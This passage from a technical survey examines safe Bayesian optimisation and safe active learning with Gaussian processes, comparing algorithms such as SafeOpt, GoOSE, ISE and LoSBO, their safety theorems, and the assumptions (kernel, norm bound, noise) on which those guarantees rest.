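The multipliers differ greatly, even though the formulas look similar. Suppose γ = 10 after 100 measurements, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the bound B on the function's norm is 1. The published formulas then give β of about 1.5 for StageOpt, 2.5 for Prajapat and colleagues, and 1,150 for SafeOpt. SafeOpt's value comes from an older theorem with a factor of 300, and a band that wide would be useless in practice. For LSE on 2,500 points, β is about 6.4, but this value is for a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process,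 while the others hold for any fixed function with a norm of at most B. Comparing the published bounds directly therefore reveals little about how many measurements safety adds.

For the safe algorithms, β² grows in proportion to γ_n, so the bounds are finite only if γ_n grows more slowly than √n. This condition holds for the squared exponential kernel but can fail for kernels that allow rough functions.

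### Counting by information

All four bounds rest on the fact that a reading at an uncertain point must reveal some information, and the total is limited. The argument for the rule of Prajapat and colleagues has four steps:

1. The band at x is at most 2βσ(x) wide. If the learner measures only where the width is at least ε, then σ(x) is at least ε/(2β) at every measured point.
2. A reading at a point with standard deviation σ(x) reveals ½ log(1 + σ(x)²/s²) units of information beyond the earlier readings.
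3. Since σ(x) is at most 1, this amount is at least ½ σ(x)² log(1 + 1/s²), and so at least ε²/(Cβ²).
4. The amounts add up to the information in all n readings together, which is at most γ_n. So n·ε²/(Cβ_n²) ≤ γ_n, and rearranging this gives the theorem.

The bound for LSE contains a 4 because LSE measures only where the band is at least 2ε wide. Every unsorted point has an ambiguity of at least ε, and the ambiguity is at most half the width of the band. Replacing ε with 2ε in the argument gives 4ε².

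The argument is loose because it treats every reading as if it provided only the minimum information. For a single setting with prior variance 1, noise variance 1 and β = 2, the learner needs 64 readings to narrow the band to a width below 0.5, but the bound allows 589. The first reading provides 0.35 units of information and the last only 0.008, but the proof counts each as 0.005.

### Whether the size of the region really matters

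SafeOpt's bound has the extra factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of reachable settings. Sui and colleagues ran their simulations on a 50 by 50 grid of settings, so if half of these are reachable, the factor is 1,251. On a 100 by 100 grid over the same area, it would be 5,001, even though the hazard function is the same and the settings are closer together.

The appendix of Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, which uses the same line of proof, shows where the factor comes from. While the certified set stays the same, the widest band among the expanders can only shrink, and the information argument limits the number of measurements before the set grows or the learner finishes. When the set grows, the new settings may have wide bands, so the proof restarts the count. Each expansion adds at least one setting, so there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| counts, and the proof allows the full number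 of measurements for each.

But the learner keeps its earlier readings when the set grows, and the information from those readings already counts toward γ_n, the limit for the whole experiment. The four-step argument doesn't use the certified set, so it holds however often the set grows. Prajapat and colleagues count information this way, and their bound has no such factor.

Their theorem gives a slightly different guarantee from SafeOpt's, so it doesn't settle the question alone, but the same count works for SafeOpt. At most Cβ_n²γ_n/ε² of SafeOpt's first n measurements can be at points with a band at least ε wide. In any other round, all the bands in M and G are narrower than ε. By the argument in Sui, Zhuang and colleagues' appendix, the certified set then either already contains the whole reachable set for accuracy ε or grows at the next update. It can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times.

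The size of the region is therefore added to the number of measurements instead of multiplying it, and the multiplicative factor is an artifact of the proof. With a basic count of 1,000 and 1,250 reachable settings, the total would be about 2,250 instead of 1.25 million. Even the added term disappears if the learner repeats the update until the set stops growing before it takes the next measurement.

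The size of the region still matters through γ_n, which depends on how many lengthscales the region spans, not on the number of grid points. A finer grid adds settings whose hazards the learner can already predict from their neighbours, so γ_n hardly changes. A longer region contains more stretches that are nearly independent, and the learner has to measure each of them, so a region ten times as long takes roughly ten times as many measurements.

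## Choosing which safe point to measure next

A certified set usually contains many settings, and which one the learner should measure next depends on its aim. The aim may be to enlarge the certified set, to find the best safe setting, or to learn an unknown function accurately wherever it can safely measure. Kim and colleagues distinguish the last two by their objective, which represents performance in safe optimisation and uncertainty in safe learning.

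### One certified set, three choices

Suppose a learner has certified settings 0 to 3 on a line as safe, but not setting 4. The safety limit on the hazard is 1, and the hazard changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Each measurement gives one reading of the hazard and one of the reward.

| Setting | Hazard band | Reward band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
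| 2 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| 4 (not certified) | 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

To enlarge the certified set, the learner should measure setting 3. If the hazard there turned out to be 0.4, the hazard at setting 4 could be at most 0.9, and the learner could certify setting 4. The other settings are too far from setting 4. Even a hazard of 0.4 at setting 2 would allow a hazard of 1.4 at setting 4.

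To find the best safe setting, the algorithm should measure setting 1 next. Setting 2 has a reward of at least 1.2, so settings 0 and 3 can't be the best. Of the two that remain, setting 1 has the wider reward band.

To learn the reward function accurately, it should measure setting 0, where the reward band is 1.6 wide.

### Where uncertainty sampling wastes measurements

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner measures the certified setting with the widest band. For the hazard, this rule picks setting 0, whose band is 0.6 wide, rather than setting 3, whose band is 0.5 wide. But no reading at setting 0 could certify setting 4 through the Lipschitz bound, so the measurement does little to enlarge the certified set. SafeOpt avoids this by measuring only possible maximisers and expanders.

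Measuring an expander can also be wasteful. The reward is at most 1.1 at setting 4 and at least 1.2 at setting 2, so certifying setting 4 doesn't help find the best setting unless it leads to better settings further on. StageOpt would still measure setting 3 in its first stage.

Turchetta and colleagues show this in a simulation where StageOpt takes many readings close to the safety limit, although the best setting is already known to be safe. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. The edge of a certified interval is just two points, but the edge of a certified region in the plane is a curve, most of which may be far from any good setting.

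### Expanding only towards a chosen setting

GoOSE, short for "goal oriented safe exploration", is the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues propose instead. It works as an add-on to any outside algorithm that picks measurements without regard to safety. The learner keeps a certified set and a larger optimistic set, which contains every setting it might still be able to certify if hazards were as low as their bands allow. It then repeats these steps:

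1. The outside algorithm picks a setting x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is certified, the learner measures its reward and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise, the learner ranks the uncertified settings in the optimistic set by how useful they would be for reaching x*. One such ranking uses the length of the shortest path to x*.
4. It takes the highest-ranked setting z that a single certified setting could help certify, and measures the hazard at

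   x = argmax of u(x) − l(x), over certified x with u(x) − l(x) > ε and l(x) + L·d(x, z) ≤ c

5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it certifies x* or x* drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case, the outside algorithm has to pick again.

If several settings share the highest rank, z can be any of them. The second condition in step 4 is SafeOpt's test for an expander, except that it uses the target z where SafeOpt allows any uncertified setting.

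In the example, suppose the outside algorithm always picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. It picks setting 1, which is certified, so the learner takes no measurements for expansion. If the reward at setting 4 could be as high as 2.0, the outside algorithm would pick that setting, and the learner would measure the hazard at setting 3.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measurement is safe and the number of hazard readings stays within a bound. Like SafeOpt's bound, theirs has the number of reachable settings as a factor. Counting information removes that factor here too, however many settings the outside algorithm picks.

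Turchetta and colleagues tested safe optimisation on random functions, using 200 points in one dimension and a 25 by 25 grid in two. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions. However, the same function served as both reward and safety measure, so the best settings were also the safest. Readings near the safety limit are least useful in such a problem, which favours GoOSE. Its advantage would probably be smaller if the best setting were close to the limit.

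### Goal-directed exploration on a map

The other tests involve an agent that moves between neighbouring squares of a grid and must find a safe path to a goal. A square counts as safe only if the agent can also reach it and return safely. In 800 random grid worlds, GoOSE found a first path with 2.5 times fewer samples than SMDP, an earlier method that ignores the goal when exploring.

Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover on height maps of 16 places on Mars. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25°. They compared GoOSE with SMDP and with SEO, a 2018 method that tries to keep total travel low. The figures are relative to SMDP.

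| Method | Samples to first path | Travel cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest samples, but its travel cost was about 18 times SEO's, which might matter more for a real rover than the number of slope readings. However, SEO does not guarantee finding a path even if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues note that a different ranking in step 3 could make GoOSE take travel into account.

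In the Mars tests, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the Gaussian process for each map with 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations, which they say could come from satellite images. A learner without such images would have to choose the lengthscale some other way. All their experiments used a fixed β of 3 and certified settings directly from the confidence band, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

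### Measuring for information about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE choose among their candidates by the width of a band, but a wide band does not always mean a useful reading. Bottero and colleagues' information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE) instead calculates how much a reading at a certified setting x would reveal about whether another setting z is safe.

Let t be the number of standard deviations between the estimate at z and the limit, (c − m(z))/σ(z). Bottero and colleagues approximate the learner's uncertainty about whether z is safe, measured as entropy in nats, by

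H(z) = ln 2 · exp(−a·t²), with a = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46

It is highest, at 0.69, when the estimate equals the limit. Two standard deviations from the limit, it is only 0.11.

A reading at x removes a share r of the variance at z:

r = ρ(x, z)² · σ(x)² / (σ(x)² + s²)

Here ρ(x, z) is the correlation between the hazards at x and z given the data so far, and s² is the noise variance. The expected fall in uncertainty about the safety of z is then

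I(x; z) = ln 2 · [exp(−a·t²) − √((1 − r)/(1 − br)) · exp(−a·t²/(1 − br))], with b = 1 − 2a ≈ 0.08

The learner finds the pair of settings x and z with the highest I(x; z), where only x must be certified, and measures x. This rule needs no Lipschitz constant.

In the earlier line example, 100 readings at x = 0 had certified the settings from 0 to 0.24. One more reading at 0.24 would give about 0.012 nats of information on the safety of settings between 0.6 and 0.7. Another reading at 0 would give at most 0.0001 nats on any setting, so ISE measures next at 0.24, the edge of the certified range.

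The formula also accounts for noise that varies between settings. If σ(x) is 0.5, the last factor in r is 0.96 with a noise variance of 0.01 but 0.2 with a noise variance of 1. A rule based on the width of the band would give the two readings the same score. Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions on functions with two equally good regions, one noisier than the other. On average over 70 runs, ISE ended closer to the best safe value than methods based on StageOpt.

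### How ISE compares with StageOpt

The main comparison used 100 random functions on a square, with 100 measurements for each. ISE certified at least as much of the square as StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants tried. A simpler method, which looks for expanders with the Gaussian process band and also needs no Lipschitz constant, did about as well as ISE. Much of the gain over StageOpt may therefore come from dropping the Lipschitz constant, and less from the information formula.

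The square was 50 lengthscales wide, so 100 measurements could explore only a small part of it. The comparison is therefore mainly about early expansion. In a separate test with a longer lengthscale, ISE and a StageOpt-like rule eventually certified the same region.

A one-dimensional test shows why the Lipschitz constant is hard to choose. The hazard was far below the limit on the left and rose gradually towards it on the right without reaching it. StageOpt classified nearly every setting as an expander when the constant was too small, so it wasted readings on the left. When the constant was too large, it ran out of expanders on the right and the safe set stopped growing there.

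Bottero and colleagues set β = 2, which makes each measurement safe with high probability but doesn't guarantee the same for all of them together. In the main comparison, about one to five of each method's 10,000 measurements (0.01% to 0.05%) broke the safety limit, far below the 2.3% that β = 2 allows at the edge of the certified set.

ISE has weaker theoretical guarantees than SafeOpt. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the certified set stops growing, the variance inside it eventually falls below any chosen value, but not that the set grows to include everything reachable. Their bound on the time this takes is also very large. If the noise variance is 0.05 and every estimate is within 0.5 of the limit, the bound for reaching a variance of 0.01 is about 8 million measurements per unit of information gain.

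Under ISE, measuring a clearly safe setting has almost no value. If a setting's estimated hazard is five standard deviations below the limit, there is almost no uncertainty about whether it is safe, even if its exact hazard is still unclear. This is sensible when the goal is to enlarge the certified set, but it makes ISE a poor rule for learning the whole function.

Like StageOpt, ISE may expand towards useless settings because it doesn't take reward into account. Fixing z at the setting x* that an outside algorithm picks would combine the two ideas, but with a short-range kernel this fails when x* is far away. At five lengthscales, the prior correlation is about 0.000004, so every certified setting looks equally uninformative about x*. GoOSE's ranking solves this by giving the learner nearer targets along a path. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the path could run through settings that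 are informative about x*.

### Learning the whole function

A learner that wants an accurate model everywhere can go back to uncertainty sampling. For a Gaussian process, the entropy of a new reading is

½ log(2πe(σ(x)² + s²))

With constant noise, the most informative single reading is therefore the one where σ(x) is largest. Schreiter et al. maximise entropy in this way while limiting the risk of failure. In its usual form, the rule for safe active learning is

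x = argmax σ(x), subject to P(g(x) > c) ≤ α

where α is the permitted probability of failure for one measurement. Here σ(x) belongs to the function the learner wants to model, which need not be the hazard. If a Gaussian process models the hazard, the constraint means that the estimate has to lie a fixed number of standard deviations below the limit. The number is 2.33 for α = 0.01 and 3.09 for α = 0.001.

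The rule has no separate step for enlarging the certified set, but the set still grows because the bands are usually widest at the edge of the explored region, so the learner measures there first. Once the safety limit prevents further expansion, the learner measures where the bands are widest in the interior.

Schreiter et al. use a Gaussian process classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions. They test the method on a simple control task where the learner explores ways to hold an inverted pendulum upright.

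### Choosing whole trajectories

In many machines, the output depends on recent inputs as well as the current one. The pressure in a fuel injection system, for example, depends on how the engine speed has changed in the last few moments. An engineer also can't switch instantly from one setting to another, so every point on the way has to be safe.

Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, let the learner choose a whole section of the input path at a time. Each section is a straight ramp from the current setting to a new end point, with m measurements along it. Each point x on the ramp combines the current inputs with several earlier ones. For a ramp τ, the rule becomes

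τ = argmax det Σ(τ), subject to P(g(x₁) ≤ c, …, g(x_m) ≤ c) > 1 − α

Here Σ(τ) is the m by m covariance matrix that the model predicts for the points on the ramp. Its determinant is large only when the points are uncertain and not strongly correlated. For two points with variance 1, the determinant is 1 if they are uncorrelated but about 0.02 if their correlation is 0.99, because the second reading would mostly repeat the first.

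Zimmer and colleagues prove that if the learner sets α = δ/N, the next N ramps are all safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the union bound again and assumes that the Gaussian process gives correct probabilities from the start.

They also prove that the average determinant tends to zero and conclude that predictions become precise on average. The conclusion doesn't follow, because strong correlation can also make the determinant small, even when variance is high. In the example above, the determinant is only 0.02 although the variance at each point is unchanged. The corrected version also limits the theorem to comparison ramps that share a starting point with the learner's own ramps. Even with this limit, the theorem can't hold for ramps through regions the learner never certifies as safe, because short-range readings elsewhere don't reduce the uncertainty there.

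### The fuel injection test

The main test used a high-pressure fluid injection system, as found in car engines. The learner controlled the engine speed and an actuation signal, and modelled the resulting pressure, which had to stay below 18 MPa. The model's input had seven dimensions, made up of current and earlier values of the two controls. The learner started from 25 ramps around a point an expert had chosen as safe, then planned 250 more, with five measurements on each.

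Zimmer and colleagues compared their learner with one that tries random ramps until one passes the same safety test. Over five repetitions, their learner reached a lower error and mapped the safe region faster. Because both learners use the same test, the comparison measures the benefit of choosing informative ramps, not how much the safety test hinders learning.

The theorem gives no protection in this test. To keep the probability of any violation below 5% over 250 ramps, α would have to be 0.0002. Zimmer and colleagues set it to at least 0.5, which allows an average of up to 125 unsafe ramps. They could accept this risk because the system interrupts a ramp as soon as the pressure exceeds the limit, so a violation ends one trial without wrecking the equipment.

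### Cheaper safety checks along a trajectory

A strict α also makes the safety check slow to compute. No simple formula gives the probability that a whole ramp is safe, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by drawing random hazard curves from the Gaussian process and counting how many exceed the limit. With M curves, the relative error for a ramp whose failure probability is close to α is about 1/√(Mα). At α = 0.0002, an error of 10% requires 500,000 curves. The learner has to repeat the check for every ramp it considers, and the test bench sits idle while it does so.

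A cheaper check comes from Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*. They first rescale each random curve h so that the limit becomes the same everywhere:

X(t) = (h(t) − m(t)) / (c − m(t))

The curve exceeds the limit somewhere on the ramp when the maximum of X exceeds 1. Let q be the median of this maximum, and let w be the largest value of σ(t)/(c − m(t)) along the ramp. A known result on Gaussian processes, the Borell–TIS inequality, then gives

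P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − q)/w)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If q is 0.4 and w is 0.19, for example, the bound is about 0.0008, so the ramp passes at α = 0.001. The learner only has to estimate a median, which takes far fewer curves than estimating how often a very rare event occurs.

In a second improvement by Tebbe and colleagues, the learner starts with 100 curves and doubles the number until it is clear whether the ramp is safe, so an obviously safe or unsafe ramp needs little computing. Their preferred method runs the new bound and this doubling procedure side by side.

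They gave each method the same computing time and averaged over ten runs. One test used Himmelblau's function, a standard mathematical test function, and the other the injection system. With α = 0.001, the results were:

| Test | Method | Ramps | Error | Accuracy of safety map | Unsafe training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau | Fixed counting | 10.6 | 0.348 | 44% | 0.0 |
| Himmelblau | Adaptive counting | 31.4 | 0.243 | 65% | 0.0 |
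| Himmelblau | Combined | 64.6 | 0.174 | 75% | 0.3 |
| Injection system | Fixed counting | 12.5 | 11.72 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Injection system | Adaptive counting | 94.9 | 11.54 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Injection system | Combined | 134.3 | 10.92 | 62% | 10.8 |

The combined method completed about six times as many ramps as fixed counting in the first test and eleven times as many in the second, which used the injection system. Most of the gain in the second test came from adaptive counting, and the new bound added a further factor of 1.4. Fixed counting was also at a large disadvantage because it drew about 410,000 curves per check in the first test and 3.3 million in the second, whatever the value of α. The elevenfold increase in ramps reduced the error on the injection system by only 7%.

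The last column is more worrying. With α = 0.001, about 134 ramps should include at most 0.13 unsafe ones on average. The learner collected 10.8 unsafe training points, which is far too many even if several came from the same ramp. Fixed counting had a similar rate, with 1.2 unsafe points in 12.5 ramps, so the new bound is unlikely to be the cause. Both methods calculate the probability of failure under the Gaussian process model, and that model must have been overconfident on this system. Faster checks let the learner run more ramps in the same time, so with an overconfident model it also breaks the limit more often.

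### Data from an earlier task

An engineer who calibrates a new engine often has data from an older one. *Safe transfer* methods use such data to make the first steps on the new system less cautious. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) models the hazards of the old and new tasks with one joint Gaussian process, so readings from the old task also narrow the bands for the new one. The rule for choosing measurements is the same as in ordinary safe active learning.

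This can take the learner across an unsafe gap. In an illustration with two separate safe regions, a model of the new task alone can't certify the second region because that region is too far from the data. The joint model certifies it using the old data.

How much this depends on the assumed similarity is clear from the earlier example in which settings between 4 and 6 are unsafe and x = 8 has a hazard of 0.5. Suppose the learner knows that the old machine also had a hazard of exactly 0.5 at x = 8, and assumes a correlation ρ between the two machines' hazards. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and β = 2, the top of the band for the new machine at x = 8 is

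0.5ρ + 2√(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 this is 1.32, above the limit of 1. The learner can certify the setting only when ρ is about 0.97 or more.

The learner can estimate ρ from the data, but at first it can measure the new machine only on the near side of the gap. Two machines that agree from 0 to 4 may still differ at 8. Transfer replaces the guarantee that the learner stays within reach of its seed with one that holds only if the two tasks are as similar as the model assumes. If they aren't, the first measurement beyond the gap may violate the safety constraint.

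### Policies trained in advance

Even with faster checks, the learner must update its Gaussian process after each measurement, then search for the best safe setting. This can take too long for real-time decisions. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) moves this computation to a training phase before the experiment.

A neural network learns to pick informative and safe measurements by training on many functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes. Because these problems are simulated, mistakes during training cause no harm. In the real experiment, the network takes the data so far and outputs the next setting in a single pass, without fitting a Gaussian process or searching. This is reportedly orders of magnitude faster, with no loss in learning quality.

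Using the network removes the explicit safety check. Ordinary safe active learning measures a setting only if the current band lies below the limit, and the proofs of safety depend on that condition. The network has only learned to avoid unsafe settings on simulated functions. A low failure rate in training is evidence of safety on similar functions, but it doesn't bound the probability of failure on a particular machine, especially one whose hazard differs from the simulated ones.

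An engineer could restore the check by fitting a Gaussian process during the experiment and rejecting any setting whose band exceeds the limit. The learner would then have to update the model after every measurement, but it could keep part of the speed gain because it would still avoid the search over settings.

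## What the safety guarantee assumes, and how it fails

Checking that the confidence band at a setting lies below the limit ensures a measurement is safe only if the band contains the true hazard. The theorems guarantee this with probability at least 1 − δ, but δ accounts only for the chance that noise makes the band miss the true hazard, not the chance that one of the theorems' assumptions is false.

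### The premises behind "safe with probability 1 − δ"

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a band m(x) ± βσ(x) that is valid for every setting and every time at once, with

β = B + (R/s) · √(log det(I + K/s²) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here R bounds the true noise, while s² and K are the assumed noise variance and the kernel table from the Gaussian process formulas. (Their first version of the formula lacks a square root on the determinant, which their next step restores.) A safety guarantee built on this band has five premises:

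1. The kernel is right, in the sense that the hazard belongs to the kernel's function space.
2. The hazard's norm in that space is at most B.
3. The noise is sub-Gaussian with a known R.
4. Every setting in the seed is safe.
5. The hazard doesn't change during the experiment.

Prajapat and colleagues rely on the same premises, with a slightly different formula for β.

The noise assumption is the easiest to check, because the user can repeat a measurement at the seed. A hundred readings there give the standard deviation of Gaussian noise to within about 7%, but the user learns little from them about rare extreme readings or the noise at other settings. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a band meant to extend two standard deviations from the estimate extends only one at a heavily measured setting, and the chance that the hazard lies above the band rises from 2.3% to 16%.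 *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* relaxes the noise assumption with bounds for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that varies between settings.

A user can often vouch for the seed from experience, for instance because a machine has run at its factory setting for years. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gets a starting policy for a robot from a simulator or old data. The policy must stay within the limit, with a margin, in every model that differs from the simulator by no more than a stated amount, so the user has to know that amount. In the version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues describe, the certified set never shrinks, so the seed stays in it even after a reading there above the limit.

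The learner can check that the hazard is stable by occasionally returning to an early setting and comparing readings. Slow drift matters in a long experiment, because a hazard that rises by 0.001 per trial is 0.5 higher after 500 trials. A learner that intersects each band with the earlier ones keeps the old, lower bounds. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adds time to the kernel so that the model can follow a changing function, but the method still needs a norm bound that holds at all times.

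### A wrong length scale

Suppose one exact reading at the seed puts the hazard 1.5 below the limit. The prior mean is at the limit, the prior variance is 1, and the kernel is squared exponential. The next candidate point is 0.5 from the seed, and the learner uses a band of two standard deviations. The table gives hazards relative to the limit, so a negative number is safe.

| | Length scale 1 | Length scale 0.3 |
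|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the seed | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Estimated hazard | −1.32 | −0.37 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Top of the band | −0.38 | 1.56 |
| Probability that the setting is unsafe | 0.2% | 35% |

A learner that assumes a length scale of 1 calculates a risk of 0.2% and certifies the setting as safe. If the true length scale is 0.3, the actual risk is 35%. In this example the learner can certify settings up to 0.67 length scales from its starting point, so if it overestimates the length scale by some factor, its first step can be too large by the same factor.

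The learner can't correct the mistake from its data in time. A single reading has the same distribution under every length scale, so it carries no information about which is right. A second reading can mislead the learner. If two exact readings at neighbouring settings are equal, the likelihood grows without limit as the length scale grows. A learner that fits the length scale by maximum likelihood will therefore be most confident when the hazard starts out flat. Tebbe and colleagues fit their kernels by maximum likelihood, which may be one reason their model was overconfident on the fuel injection system.

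*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off for antenna settings, where changing the length scale widened the certified region but raised the risk of choosing unsafe points. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that many researchers fix the kernel's parameters in advance because wrong ones have led to violations, but that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

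Fiedler and colleagues also tested wrong kernels, using a band that was valid for the assumed kernel. With a length scale four times too long, roughly one run in ten broke the limit. A length scale five times too short hurt performance more. Using the wrong family of kernel with the right length scale hardly changed performance.

### Why users can't supply the norm bound

In the same example, a hazard that is 1.5 below the limit at the seed and reaches the limit at a distance of 0.5 has a norm of at least 3.2 if the length scale is 1. The step to 0.5 is therefore certainly safe if the user knows that the norm is below 3.2, and it may be unsafe otherwise. With a length scale of 0.3, the threshold falls to 1.55, so a value of B can only be interpreted together with its kernel.

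Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm. For some kernels it is a weighted sum of squares, and for others an energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These expressions are useful in proofs, but Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic case where they could be used to turn engineering knowledge into a number. Exact values at a few points give only a lower bound, like the 3.2 above, but safety requires an upper bound. The number can't be found by trial and error either, because the first bad guess may cause the accident. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice while their safety depends on this number.

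### The widths that people use

In practice, researchers have mostly set β to a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid width.

They first checked how often a band with β = 2 misses part of the function. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each. On average, the band failed somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The reported standard deviation of 3,882 is close to the largest possible for that average, so the band probably failed almost every time for some functions and almost never for others. They describe taking readings between 0 and 1 but checking the band from −2 to 2, so many of the misses may lie where the learner had no data.

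A confidence band can fail to contain the function without leading to an unsafe measurement, so they also ran SafeOpt. They did 10,000 runs per function, with 20 measurements in each run. The same function determined both reward and safety, and the permitted failure probability for the valid formula was 1%. Final performance is the reward of the setting that looks best at the end, as a percentage of the best possible reward, with both rewards measured from the safety threshold.

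| Width | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

In the text, Fiedler and colleagues illustrate the danger of β = 2 with a function on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The table shows that this was the worst of the 100 functions and that the average was about a seventh as high. The worst case is still the right test, because the guarantee is meant to hold for every function. With B = 2.5, the average of 0.859% is below the 1% target, but a user whose machine resembled the worst function would face a risk of 13%.

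The usual defence of small constants is that valid bands are so wide that exploration stops, and the last two rows support it. With the true norm, β is at least 10, five times the usual value, and 30% of runs did not get started. A user who doesn't know the norm has to guess high, and with a guess of twice the true value, 68% of runs did not get started. For someone who can tolerate an occasional violation, β = 2 may be more sensible. Fiedler and colleagues reply that such a user is solving a different problem, a cautious search without a hard safety limit.

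The stalling may also be partly due to one setting. As the paper describes its main comparison, the noise never exceeds 0.01, but the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. With B = 10 and a prior variance of 1, the band after one reading then extends 1.03 either side of the estimate, although the reading is accurate to 0.01. If the process assumed a standard deviation of 0.01, the band would extend only 0.14 either side and would still be valid. Valid widths do slow exploration, but the comparison may exaggerate how much.

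### Safety from a Lipschitz bound alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO (short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization"), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a reading y at x, it certifies every setting x′ with

y + E + L · d(x, x′) ≤ c

The proof combines two bounds. The true hazard at x is at most y + E, and it rises by at most L · d(x, x′) between x and x′. If both bounds hold, every measurement is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose among certified settings, so a wrong kernel or a small β can waste measurements but can't cause a violation.

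In the same experiment, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached the best final performance, 90.90%. A related algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, applies the same check without dividing the settings into a grid, which makes it practical in more than about three dimensions.

Both premises are easier to interpret than a norm. An engineer may know from physics or a detailed simulation how fast a quantity can change. But in the experiment, the learner used a constant only 10% above the true one, a precision no real user would have. Tests with wrong kernels could not expose this weakness, because LoSBO's safety does not depend on the kernel.

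The noise premise excludes Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound. If a user sets E to three standard deviations of such noise and takes 500 readings, the chance that at least one falls more than E below the true hazard is about 49%. LoSBO never averages readings or withdraws a certificate, so one such reading can cause it to certify unsafe settings permanently. Fiedler and colleagues don't prove that LoSBO explores everything it could, and they suspect that in some unusual cases it doesn't.

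### Learning the bound from random functions

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. In their example, a system multiplies its state by a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the state shrinks almost to zero if a = 0.9999 and grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. Because such a small change in a can make the system unstable, the hazard may change most sharply near the edge of the safe region, where the learner relies most on smoothness.

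Their method estimates the norm during the experiment. At each step, the learner generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that agree with the readings so far, apart from noise. It discards the functions with the largest norms, just under 80 of them, and takes the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network can raise this value but not lower it. The learner also computes separate norms for small regions around its measurements, so that rough behaviour far away doesn't slow it down.

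With the parameters used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of about 89%, at 99% confidence over the draw of random functions. In a test on 200 functions, the norm estimate fell below the true norm twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt measured unsafe settings when its assumed bound on the norm was B = 1, and it did not find the best setting in time when B = 25. The new method found the best setting without measuring any unsafe ones.

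The theorem assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same random generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a Bayesian prior. The user must also choose the kernel, and Tokmak and colleagues generated their test functions from the kernel they assumed.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the norm. The user supplies a generator of random functions, which may include sudden jumps. The band at each setting runs from the lowest to the highest value among the generated functions that fit the data. For 100 settings with one reward and one hazard, a failure probability of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the paper's formula requires about 9,000 functions at every step. On a real pendulum, the learner improved the controller in 20 trials without a violation.

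The guarantee covers each step separately, so a 5% failure probability per step guarantees nothing about 20 steps taken together. It is also an average over the functions that the generator could produce. A learner could have a 95% guarantee and still fail every time on 5% of machines. SafeOpt's theory assumes a norm bound B and gives a stronger guarantee, which covers every function within that bound. An average guarantee is enough for a user who believes that the generator describes the machines they will meet, but it is of little use to someone whose machine is unusual.

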